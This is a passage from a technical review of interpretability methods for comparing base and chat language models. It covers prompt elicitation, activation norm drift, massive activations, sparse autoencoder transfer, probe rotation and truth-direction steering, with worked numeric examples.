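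The effects are visible in Liu and colleagues' tests. The Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the questions with no template at all, which is how one would expect a chat model to behave. The researchers then compared prompts on five sets of mathematics problems. The average scores were:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
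| Qwen's chat-style template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Plain-text dialogue template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

These base models scored highest when given only the question, and adding four examples lowered the larger model's score by more than a third. Someone who added examples out of habit would have underestimated that model and wrongly credited post-training with the difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which is plausible because the pretraining data did include question-and-answer data. By contrast, they call DeepSeek-V3-Base a nearly pure base model because it rarely answered bare questions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns for similar reasons that Qwen2.5 may not represent base models in general.

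A model's family is a poor guide, however. The Qwen 1.5 base model worked in a chat template, but the more recent Qwen3-1.7B base model wrote gibberish in one. Ansari's results for Qwen are also mixed. Three Qwen base models already had strong favourites among the numbers from 1 to 30, with 45% to 50% of their probability on the wrong numbers, while the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B were near 11% and 6%. The three high figures would fit with instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, but Qwen2.5-7B was also at 11%.

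Other developers move parts of post-training to an earlier stage. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding the markers for multi-turn chats during mid-training, which falls between ordinary pretraining and post-training. A checkpoint from before mid-training has random embeddings for the markers, while one from after it has learned to use them, though neither has been post-trained. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses and explains why. A base model trained on such text could refuse like a chat model without any post-training.

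Such a base model is still a fair control for post-training, since its weights differ from the chat model's only by what post-training changed, but it is a poor one for testing whether learning to be an assistant leaves a model's representations intact. If the model learned to refuse in pretraining, the comparison will find little change in how it represents harmful requests, because the change took place earlier. Learning to refuse will then seem to have had little effect on those representations. This problem matters less when the comparison finds a large difference, as Jang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5, even though its base model had probably seen instruction data.

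Older models avoid some of this material. The web text for LLaMA 1 dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Pythia's training text is public. But these models are weaker, and a base model that writes nonsense is a bad control for other reasons. For many studies, a better choice is a recent model with open training data, such as OLMo 2, or several checkpoints of one model from before and after the developers added instruction data. Where neither is available, researchers can at least look for signs of the problem with Liu and colleagues' test, which measures how often the base model answers a bare question.

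### Varying the number of examples

A researcher who tests only one number of examples can't tell whether the examples just got the base model to attempt the task or also produced the behaviour being studied. The researcher can learn more by testing both models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples and plotting, against the number of examples, each model's probability of giving a valid answer and the difference between the models on the property of interest, such as how well a truth probe separates true from false statements.

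Suppose the base model's probability of a valid answer rises up to four examples and then levels off, and the difference between the models shrinks and levels off at the same point. The part of the difference that disappeared was probably due to elicitation, and the rest is an effect of the weights on prompts of this kind. If the difference keeps shrinking after four examples, the later ones are doing something other than getting the model to answer. This probably happened with the later examples in Lin and colleagues' tests, where the base Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 between three and eight examples while its helpfulness score fell from 4.22 to 4.08. The additional examples were changing what kind of answer the model gave.

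Adding examples can improve performance on one measure and worsen it on another. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of single-turn examples from zero to three, Mistral-7B-v0.2 got better at the first turn of a conversation and worse at the second. Choosing the measure in advance is therefore safer, as is repeating the test at each number of examples with several random sets in different orders.

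Shuffling the labels is a useful control at each point. It removes the link between statements and labels but keeps the length, the format and the number of TRUE and FALSE labels the same. If the two models' activations become just as similar with shuffled labels, the format or the length was responsible. If they become more similar only with correct labels, the examples conveyed the task, and the researcher still has to find out whether the base model represents the Seattle sentence as false without that help. The most direct way to find out is to apply the same probe at the end of the bare sentence, before any question or example.

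## Changes in the size of activations

Reading both models' activations at the end of the same bare sentence removes every difference in input, but the two activations can still differ in length. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and norm drift is a change in this length between checkpoints. If post-training multiplied every entry of the Seattle activation by 1.3, the vector would be 30% longer but point in the same direction. The distance between the old and new activations would be large, although the model might represent the sentence just as before.

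### Why length can change without a change in content

A layer normalises the residual stream vector before using it. Many current models do this with RMSNorm, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write out as

normalised x_i = g_i × x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √(mean of x_i² over all entries)

The g_i are learned weights called gains. If every x_i grows by 30%, RMS(x) grows by 30% too, and the factor cancels. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the entries, and the factor cancels there too.

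Post-training can also change the normalisation gains. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 1 between the gains before and after post-training, so tuning only rescaled them uniformly and did not change the relative weighting of entries in the normalisation step.

Probes also get little information from an activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models, including the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes on the raw vectors, while probes given only the length were close to chance. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), the best probe for syntactic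 links between words in GPT-2 scored almost the same on normalised activations (0.7741) as on raw ones (0.7755).

### Where length still matters

Normalisation cancels scale only in what a layer takes in. The layer then adds its output to the original vector, which still has its full length:

new h = h + F(normalised h)

Suppose F produces an update of length 10 at right angles to h. The update turns h by 5.7 degrees if h has length 100, but by only 4.4 degrees if h has length 130. So the longer vector behaves like a scaled copy of the shorter one only if the later updates have grown by the same factor. This also affects patching between models, because a base activation that is shorter than the one it replaces gives the chat model's later updates more weight.

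Differences in activation size also affect steering, where a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model towards some property. If the chat model's activations are longer, adding a truth vector of fixed length changes their direction less, so the chat model may wrongly seem less responsive to steering towards truth. Scaling the vector to each model's typical activation length avoids this.

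Aparin and Gaintseva also found that the length of activation vectors affects the quality of the generated text. When they rotated activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, and changed the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. So even if a probe can detect a property without using activation length, the property's effects may still depend on that length.

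Probes with a fixed threshold are also sensitive to scale. Suppose a truth probe gives a sentence about Paris a score of 6 and the Seattle sentence a score of 4, and labels anything above 5 as true. If the chat model's activations are 1.3 times as long, the scores become 7.8 and 5.2, and the probe labels both sentences true. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the accuracy falls. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the chat model has come to represent false statements as true.

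### How length enters a distance

Write h_b for the base activation and h_c for the chat activation. Let r be the chat length divided by the base length, and θ the angle between the vectors. Expanding the square of the difference gives

|h_c − h_b|² = |h_c|² + |h_b|² − 2 |h_c| |h_b| cos θ = |h_b|² (1 + r² − 2r cos θ)

Dividing by the base length gives the relative distance:

d = √(1 + r² − 2r cos θ)

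If two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and equal lengths, then d = √0.04 = 0.20. If the cosine similarity is the same but r = 1.3, then d = √0.142 ≈ 0.38, so the difference in length alone nearly doubles the apparent change.

Rearranging the formula separates the two contributions:

d² = (r − 1)² + 2r (1 − cos θ)

At r = 1.3, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.052, so the difference in length accounts for 63% of the squared distance. The relative distance is 0.38 if we divide by the base length and 0.29 if we divide by the chat length. Studies that report a relative distance should also report r and the cosine, so that readers can tell how much of the distance comes from length.

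### When removing length hides a change

Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes norm drift, but it can also hide a feature that post-training really strengthened. Take an invented activation with a component of 3 along the truth direction and 4 along everything else, so that its length is 5. Tuning doubles the truth component to 6 and leaves the rest alone. After rescaling, the components look like this:

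| Invented activation | Truth component | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, before tuning | 3 | 4 |
| Raw, after tuning | 6 | 4 |
| Rescaled, before tuning | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled, after tuning | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The truth component has doubled, but after rescaling it seems to have grown by only 39%, and the rest of the vector seems to have shrunk by about 30% even though tuning did not change it. The rescaled numbers are closer to what the next layer receives and the raw numbers are closer to what earlier layers output, so which to use depends on the question being studied.

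The problem is worse for a single component, such as an attention head. Suppose the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found to be stronger in the chat model write the same vector at twice the length. A researcher who rescaled each head's output before comparing the models would find a cosine of 1 and report no change.

### A few very large activations

Some tokens have far longer activation vectors than others. Sun and colleagues found that a few entries in LLaMA2-7B's vectors were thousands of times larger than the rest, and named them massive activations. The largest was about 2,600, while the median entry was 0.2. In this model, they appeared in only two of a vector's 4,096 entries, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or newline.

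The values of these massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model could no longer predict text at all, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The model seems to use them as constants. They also mostly survive fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found them with largely the same positions and values in the chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, although in Mixtral-8x7B they disappeared from the newline token. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found them in the same two entries in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a descendant of LLaMA2-7B also trained on images.

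*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge in one layer and then keep a stable length and direction across inputs, even in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one feed-forward block, whose output contains massive activations when a single entry in its input passes a certain value.

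The size of a model's largest activations is only loosely related to how well the model predicts text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activations from 3,818 to 12,275 but changed perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.4. A large difference between two checkpoints' largest activations is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints differ in ability.

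One such token can dominate an average. Suppose 99 tokens have vectors of length 25 and the start token has length 2,600. The mean length is about 51, twice that of an ordinary token, while the median is 25. The start token accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared lengths, so a mean squared difference between two models would depend almost entirely on that token.

The size of activations can also change at different rates at document boundaries and at regular tokens. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) tracked the root mean square of the activations' entries while training a model that gained layers during training. This value rose from 119 to 425 at document boundaries, but only from 7.1 to 11.5 at regular tokens. A single average over all tokens would have greatly overstated the growth at regular tokens.

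Large entries distort cosines as well. Suppose two vectors share one entry of 100, and their remaining entries form orthogonal vectors of length 20. Their cosine is 10,000 / 10,400, or about 0.96. Without the shared entry, it is 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five entries accounted for most of the variation in similarity in the language models they studied. In many cases, removing a single entry completely changed which tokens were similar to each other. They recommend standardising each entry (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before measuring similarity.

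The position of these activations can also depend on the prompt. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the start-of-text token if there is one, and otherwise at the first full stop. This matters for truth probes, which often read the activations at the full stop that ends a statement. If a researcher gives the start-of-text token only to the chat model, the full stop after "France" may have a massive activation in the base model and an ordinary one in the chat model. Placing other sentences before the Seattle sentence can also make the activation at its full stop ordinary, because that full stop is no longer the first.

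### Using one model's dictionary on the other

An experiment in 2024 shows how much a few long vectors can affect a comparison of base and chat models. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They used activations from a middle layer and unformatted text from the Pile, a large public collection that includes many web pages. They replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the text. If the base model's autoencoder works on the chat model, the two models' activations are probably similar.

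The dictionaries failed badly on the other model's longest vectors. The experimenters set a length threshold for each model pair and looked at which tokens exceeded it:

| Model | Share of tokens above the threshold | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.19% | 63% start-of-text, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.22% | 53% start-of-text, 46% newlines |
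| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base | 0.05% | All start-of-text |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 0.17% | 29% start-of-text, the rest within the first ten positions |
| Gemma v1 2B, both versions | 0.19% | All start-of-text |

They then left these tokens out. The next table gives the chat models' prediction loss on the Pile, where lower is better:

| Chat model | Original activations | Chat model's own dictionary | Base model's dictionary |
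|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 |

In predicting ordinary text, the base dictionary did almost as well as the chat model's own for Mistral, and better for Qwen. But it explained less of the variance in the chat models' activations (61% compared with 69% in Mistral, and 59% compared with 76% in Qwen). Some of what differs between the base and chat models therefore seems to matter little for predicting ordinary text, though it could still matter in conversation.

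The experimenters partly checked this with about 50 instructions and the Mistral chat model's responses. On the responses, the loss was 0.49 with the base dictionary and 0.46 with the chat model's own. This is good evidence of similarity in that layer, but later layers may differ more. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on web text, but that their activations in later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following.

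Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. The base dictionary gave a loss of 10.12, which was not much better than the 12.45 from replacing the chat model's activations at that layer with zeros. The dictionary's explained variance was −1,499%, which means its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. A dictionary that always produced the average activation would have scored 0%.

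The experimenters attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma v1's base and chat models. This fits with *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), which reports that the relative weight change from base to chat model fell by about an order of magnitude between the first and second generations of Gemma. But the size of a weight change doesn't show how the activations changed. They may have become longer, the properties may have moved to other directions, or both may have happened.

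The length of the chat activations may explain some of the failure. The base dictionary switched on 219 latents per token in the Gemma chat model, compared with 60 for the chat model's own dictionary. A latent switches on when its input passes a learned threshold, so longer activations can switch on more latents, much as they pushed the Seattle sentence over the probe's threshold. Rescaling the chat activations to the base model's typical length and repeating the test would show how much of the failure is due to length.

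For Mistral, the experimenters also found a cheap way to handle the outliers. They continued training the base dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million tokens needed to train a dictionary from scratch. These results cover all tokens, including the outliers:

| Dictionary used on the Mistral chat model | Variance explained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
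| Base model's | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Base model's after further training | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Chat model's own | 69.4% | 1,054 |

The base dictionary's error was 1,327 without the outliers, which made up about 0.2% of the tokens and raised the error more than 500-fold. For Qwen, 2.5 million activations were enough for a similar repair. The experimenters didn't try the repair on Gemma.

The small amount of training needed suggests that the outliers are easy to learn, which makes sense if they are nearly constant. However, the repaired dictionary has also learned from the chat model, so it is a poor test of whether the two models represent things in the same way. It can be useful for studying the chat model, but the unrepaired dictionary is better for measuring what changed.

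### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Different kinds of post-training might change the size of activations by different amounts. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest activation in base and chat versions of Qwen2.5. From base to chat, it stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7-billion model, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32-billion model. The changes were mainly in late layers. This suggests that post-training has no uniform effect on the largest activations, but the comparison doesn't separate the stages of post-training or measure the length of ordinary activation vectors.

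*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares the stages of post-training separately in Olmo 3 7B. The model's developers published checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference training), and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Dalton ran the checkpoints on written solutions to addition problems and measured the relative distance d between their activations. The activations changed much more from supervised fine-tuning to DPO than from DPO to reinforcement learning.

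Because d depends on both length and angle, these distances by themselves could reflect norm drift. But Dalton also translated the activations into predictions over the vocabulary, and the differences between those predictions followed a similar pattern. The translation includes a normalisation step, which would have cancelled a uniform change in length. At least some of the change was therefore in direction.

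At first glance, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found the opposite. They compared four models before and after further training on mathematics. Three had reinforcement learning on answers the model wrote during training, and one had DPO. "Activation intensity" mostly rose with reinforcement learning but showed no clear trend with DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the changes over the longest stretch of text tested were:

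| Model and training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, reinforcement learning | 0.000576 | 0.000652 | +13% |
| Mistral, reinforcement learning | 0.000301 | 0.000360 | +20% |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 0.000494 | 0.000490 | −1% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated activation intensity by multiplying the signal on each connection between two parts of the model by the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that signal, and then averaging the absolute values. Intensity is therefore different from the length, or norm, of an activation vector. If every activation became 30% longer and normalisation cancelled the effect, the gradients would shrink by the same factor and intensity would not change. Either measure can change without the other.

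Each model processed its own answers, so the text also differed between models, although Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length. The single DPO model also comes from a different family than the Mistral and DeepSeek models, so the contrast may partly reflect the family. The two studies give some evidence that these training methods change a model's internal processing differently, but they don't show which method causes more norm drift. Measuring the median activation norm of ordinary tokens at each of Olmo 3's checkpoints would be a simple way to find out.

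### Choosing a correction

| Correction | What it removes | What it can miss or hide |
|---|---|---|
| One scale per model and layer | A difference in length shared by all tokens | Growth at only some tokens |
| Length 1 for every token | All differences in length | A feature that became stronger |
| Median over tokens | The influence of a few extreme tokens | A real change at rare tokens |
| Separate results for outliers | The mixing of outliers with ordinary tokens | Changes that depend on where the cutoff lies |

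For most comparisons, one scale per model and layer is a good default. A researcher divides each model's activations at a layer by their median length over ordinary tokens. This removes the overall difference in size between the models but keeps the differences in length between tokens of the same model. The median is safer than a mean that includes the start token, because that one token could determine the mean almost by itself. A single scale is not enough if the ratio of activation lengths between the models varies a lot from one kind of text to another.

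Rescaling every token's activation vector to length 1 works for questions about direction, such as whether a truth probe separates true from false statements. It also gives the start token no more weight than any other. But a few large entries can still dominate the cosine between two vectors, because rescaling changes every entry in a vector by the same factor. Fixing that requires standardising the entries or leaving out the largest ones. A comparison between models should use the same means and standard deviations to standardise both, since using each model's own could remove part of the difference under study.

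A median over tokens reliably describes the typical token, but post-training may matter most at a few unusual ones. If the chat model's activations differed only in false statements, which made up 2% of the tokens, the median difference could be zero. Outliers are worth reporting separately for a similar reason. In the dictionary experiment, the Qwen chat model had over three times as many outliers as its base model, and most were not start-of-text tokens. Removing them made the dictionaries comparable but also removed a difference between the models.

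Applying several corrections shows whether a finding depends on which one is used. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) did this for a measure of how the residual stream develops across layers. The measure was below a reference value in all 16 models tested, both after normalising each token and after removing the direction with the most variation. When the start token was skipped, the measure was below the reference value in every model except the small Pythia-70M. Some models were below it only with such corrections. The very long vectors therefore affected the gap between the measure and the reference value, sometimes strongly, but did not create it.

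It is also useful to record the direction of the drift. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends tracking whether activations extend outward from the base model or retract, along with the mean and largest shift. For the Seattle sentence, a researcher could report that the chat activation is 30% longer than the base activation, their cosine is 0.98, and their relative distance is 0.38 before rescaling and 0.20 after it.

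## Changes in what a direction means

In basis drift, post-training changes the direction that represents a property such as truth. A probe fitted to the old direction can then fail, and rescaling cannot correct for the drift.

### Why directions usually stay in place

The task of predicting text doesn't determine which direction represents truth. Suppose a researcher multiplies every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. Every activation h becomes Rh, but the two changes cancel inside each layer, so the model's predictions stay the same. This still works with RMSNorm if its gains are first merged into the next weight matrix, because a rotation preserves length. Any model therefore has infinitely many rotated copies that behave identically.

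There is no reason to expect the activation spaces of two models to be aligned if the models started from different random weights. Both may represent truth, but in unrelated directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A probe trained on one such model is useless on the other, but its failure is not evidence about what either model represents.

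A chat model inherits the orientation of its residual stream from the base model. Post-training does little to change it, because rotating the whole stream leaves the training loss the same, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Common optimisers can cause some drift because they scale the update for each weight separately, but post-training is short, which limits the drift. The weights of individual neurons also tend to change little. Du and colleagues identified ten neurons in the last layer of each model that seem to regulate its confidence, and eight of the ten were the same in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would produce almost no overlap, since the layer has thousands of neurons.

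The direction that represents a single property can still change while the rest of the residual stream stays the same. If earlier layers represent whether a statement is true along a new direction, and later layers read it from there, the change doesn't hurt the model's performance.

A measured direction can also change when the original truth signal has not. Suppose post-training adds a new vector u to the activation of every false statement, perhaps to mark an error by the user. The difference-in-means direction then changes from t to t − u. If u is as long as t and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.71, but the old truth signal is as strong as before and the old probe works just as well.

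### A rotation that breaks a probe

Take an invented model with only two numbers in its activations. The first is 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. The second is 1 if the statement names France and −1 if it names the United States. The truth probe labels a statement true when the first number is positive. Post-training then rotates every activation by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x):

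| Statement | Before | After | Old probe's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | false |
| Seattle is in the United States | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | true |
| Seattle is in France | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | false |
| Paris is in the United States | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | true |

The old probe now gets two of the four statements right, which is chance. Its labels depend only on which country the statement names. But the second number still separates true from false perfectly, and the distances between statements haven't changed. Someone who reused only the old probe would wrongly report that post-training had destroyed the model's representation of truth.

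Smaller rotations may go unnoticed. In this example, the old probe makes no mistakes until the angle between the old and new truth directions passes about 63 degrees (a cosine of 0.45). A probe can therefore transfer successfully even when the direction has moved a good deal, so a researcher who wants to know whether it moved has to measure the cosine as well as the accuracy.

### Five ways to compare, from strict to lenient

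| Comparison | Changes that do not affect the result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the base model's probe | Almost none | Rotation looks like lost information |
| Fit a new probe to the chat model | Any move to a new direction | A much weaker signal can look intact |
| Align the models with a rotation, then reuse the probe | A rotation that all properties share | A property that moved on its own looks lost |
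| Align them with a general linear map, then reuse the probe | Rotation, stretching, shrinking and skewing | The map can undo real changes |
| Compute CKA | Rotation and a change in overall scale | A property with little variance can vanish unnoticed |

Reusing a probe trained on one model tests whether the other model represents truth along the same direction. If the score uses a fixed threshold, a change in the length of the activation vectors can also lower it, so AUC is a safer measure.

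A newly fitted probe shows whether any direction still separates true from false. This suits a claim that information survived, but the probe can succeed even when the signal is almost gone. If post-training shrank the first number in the example from 2 to 0.02, a new probe would still classify all four statements correctly. Noise in real activations limits how weak a signal a probe can detect, but a model's later layers may stop responding to the signal long before it becomes that weak. It helps to report the gap between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group, and to test by patching whether the signal still affects the answer.

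To align two models with a rotation, a researcher runs both on the same texts and finds the rotation R that minimises

sum over texts s of |R h_base(s) − h_chat(s)|²

This has an exact solution. A probe direction w in the base model becomes Rw in the chat model. A general linear map allows any matrix M in place of R, and an affine map also adds a constant vector.

These maps have far more parameters than a probe. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe has about 4,100, a rotation has 8.4 million and an affine map has 16.8 million. The full set of city statements has only 1,496 examples, fewer than the 4,096 entries in an activation, so a linear map could match the chat activations on all of them exactly, even if those activations were random numbers. A researcher has to fit the map on far more than 1,496 statements' worth of text and test it on other text.

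Fitting the map on general text unrelated to truth makes the test more informative. If the old probe fails on the chat model but the mapped probe works, the truth direction moved along with the others, which is only a change of coordinates. If the mapped probe also fails but a newly fitted one works, the truth direction moved relative to the others. This is a real change in how the model organises information, but the information is still there.

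CKA, or centred kernel alignment, needs no map. It compares the pattern of similarities among texts in one model with the pattern in the other. In its linear form, with C_bc the covariance between base and chat activations, C_bb and C_cc the covariances within each model, and |C| the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries,

CKA = |C_bc|² / (|C_bb| × |C_cc|)

CKA is 1 for the rotated example above, but it gives most of the weight to the components that vary most. Suppose topic shifts an activation by 3 in either direction, truth shifts it by 1, and post-training removes the truth component completely. CKA is then 81 / (√82 × 9), or 0.994. A researcher might read that as near-perfect preservation, even though the model no longer represents truth.

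### How much an affine map can absorb

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between models that never had a common basis. Each pair came from one family but differed in size, so even the number of entries in the vectors was different. They ran one model up to a middle or later layer, mapped its activations into the other model, and let that model finish. The table shows the prediction loss on web text, where lower is better:

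| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models lost some accuracy but still predicted text reasonably well. When the researchers mapped the 160M Pythia model's activations into the 70M model's space, a probe trained on the 70M model was about as accurate on them as a probe trained directly on the 160M model.

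If separately trained models of different sizes pass this test, a base model and its own chat version will almost certainly pass it too, so passing would be weak evidence that post-training left the model's representations intact. Comparing several maps on the same pair is more informative. If leaving the activations alone works as well as the best affine map, the coordinates barely changed. If a rotation is needed, the coordinates drifted. If only a general map works, post-training also changed the relative strength of different properties or the angles between them.

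Chen and colleagues also report losses for a round trip from the smaller model to the larger one and back, which were within 1% of the smaller model's own loss for all three pairs. But the larger model's remaining layers never run in that test, and the training objective favored maps that undo each other. The result therefore shows that the map to the larger model is nearly reversible, but not that the larger model can use the mapped activations.

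A good average fit can also hide failures on particular properties. Mapped steering vectors meant to make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well overall, and following instructions is one of the main things post-training teaches. The maps were also trained only on general internet text, so their quality on text in a chat template is unknown.

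### Rotations in post-trained weights

Xinyu He and Xianghui Cao found rotations in the weights of post-trained models. Their paper, *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. With activations written as rows, the columns of U are input directions, the columns of V are the matching output directions, and the singular values in Σ give the strength of each pair. Comparing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a version trained on long written reasoning, they found that

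W_post ≈ α (UQ) Σ (VQ)ᵀ

Here α is a single scaling factor and Q is a rotation that is nearly the same for a matrix's inputs and outputs. A control pair of Qwen base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data did not show this pattern.

He and Cao conclude that the matched rotation holds the core of what the model learns in post-training. When they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.1% to zero. Accuracy returned to 84.5% when they applied the input side's rotation to the output side as well.

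A very small change in the weights can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the directions for truth and other properties have rotated in the residual stream. For example, if a matrix has 1 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the two zeros to 0.01 hardly affects what the matrix does, but it turns the input and output singular vectors by the same angle, about 32 degrees. When two singular values are almost equal, a slight change to the matrix can mix their singular vectors. Large weight matrices have many pairs of nearly equal singular values.

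The experiment that undid the rotation on one side has a similar weakness. Combining the output vectors from one decomposition with the input vectors from another mismatches the pairs, so the matrix computes something else. The mismatch would damage a model even if post-training had hardly changed it. The model's collapse therefore shows that the pairing matters, but not that the rotation contains what the model learned.

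He and Cao used CKA to compare the activations of the original and edited reasoning models. Similarity dropped, starting at the first layer, when they broke the pairing, and it recovered when they restored it. CKA is unaffected by rotation, so the recovery can't show whether individual directions returned to their original orientations. The study is good evidence that the weights of a post-trained model stay closely tied to those of its base. It doesn't test whether the truth direction has drifted, which would require activations on true and false statements.

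### Knowledge and truth in Du and colleagues' experiments

Du and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison. They mainly compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, along with a version of each model that had only supervised fine-tuning. They added two smaller comparisons for refusal, with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B.

They first asked where a model holds the knowledge it needs to judge a statement. Every model received the same plain prompt, with two true and two false labelled examples, then a final statement and the words "This statement is:". They patched activations from a true statement into a run on a false one, one layer and token position at a time, and recorded

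log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

Averaging this over many pairs of statements gives a map of the places that affect the answer. In both versions of Llama, the important places were the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token of the prompt. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and chat models correlated at 0.981 to 0.998. One set came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the result isn't limited to facts absent from that training. The Mistral results were similar, except on one set of statements, where the fine-tuned version did the task too poorly for the patching to be informative.

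These correlations compare only where effects occur. Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own range and set the lower half of that range to zero, which removes weak effects and any overall difference in strength. Even highly correlated maps could differ a lot at a single location. For statements that one number is smaller than another, the two Llama maps had a correlation of 0.98, but the largest gap between them was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

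Patching activations from one model into the other also tests whether their content is the same in both. Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. They report this result only as heat maps, without a success rate. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones.

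A rotation of the whole residual stream can't explain this result, since it would break patching in both directions. The chat model's later layers may have learned to use new information while still being able to use the old kind, as Du and colleagues propose. Alternatively, unfamiliar activations may disturb the base model more easily, or the chat activations may differ in norm. Rescaling the chat activations to the base model's typical norm before patching them in would test whether norm is the cause. Format is not a confound here, because every model read the same text.

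Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means truth direction at the last token of bare statements for the base, fine-tuned and chat versions of Llama. These directions had high cosine similarity. The base model's probe also transferred well on all six test sets. On the chat model, its accuracy was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of the chat model's own probe.

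They then used the directions to flip the models' answers. They added the direction to a false statement's activations, or subtracted it for a true one, in layers 8 to 12 of Llama. This time the prompts contained the four examples. The effect is the share of the largest possible change, so for false statements,

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). In the chat version of Llama, the results were:

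| Statements about | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction separates true from false statements in the chat model, and it changes the chat model's answers as effectively as the chat model's own direction does. The effect on answers makes this stronger evidence than the probes alone. The researchers learned the direction from bare statements and applied it to prompts with examples, so it also worked on a different kind of input. For plain text, these experiments make a large drift in the truth direction of these models very unlikely.

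### Whether format explains the refusal result

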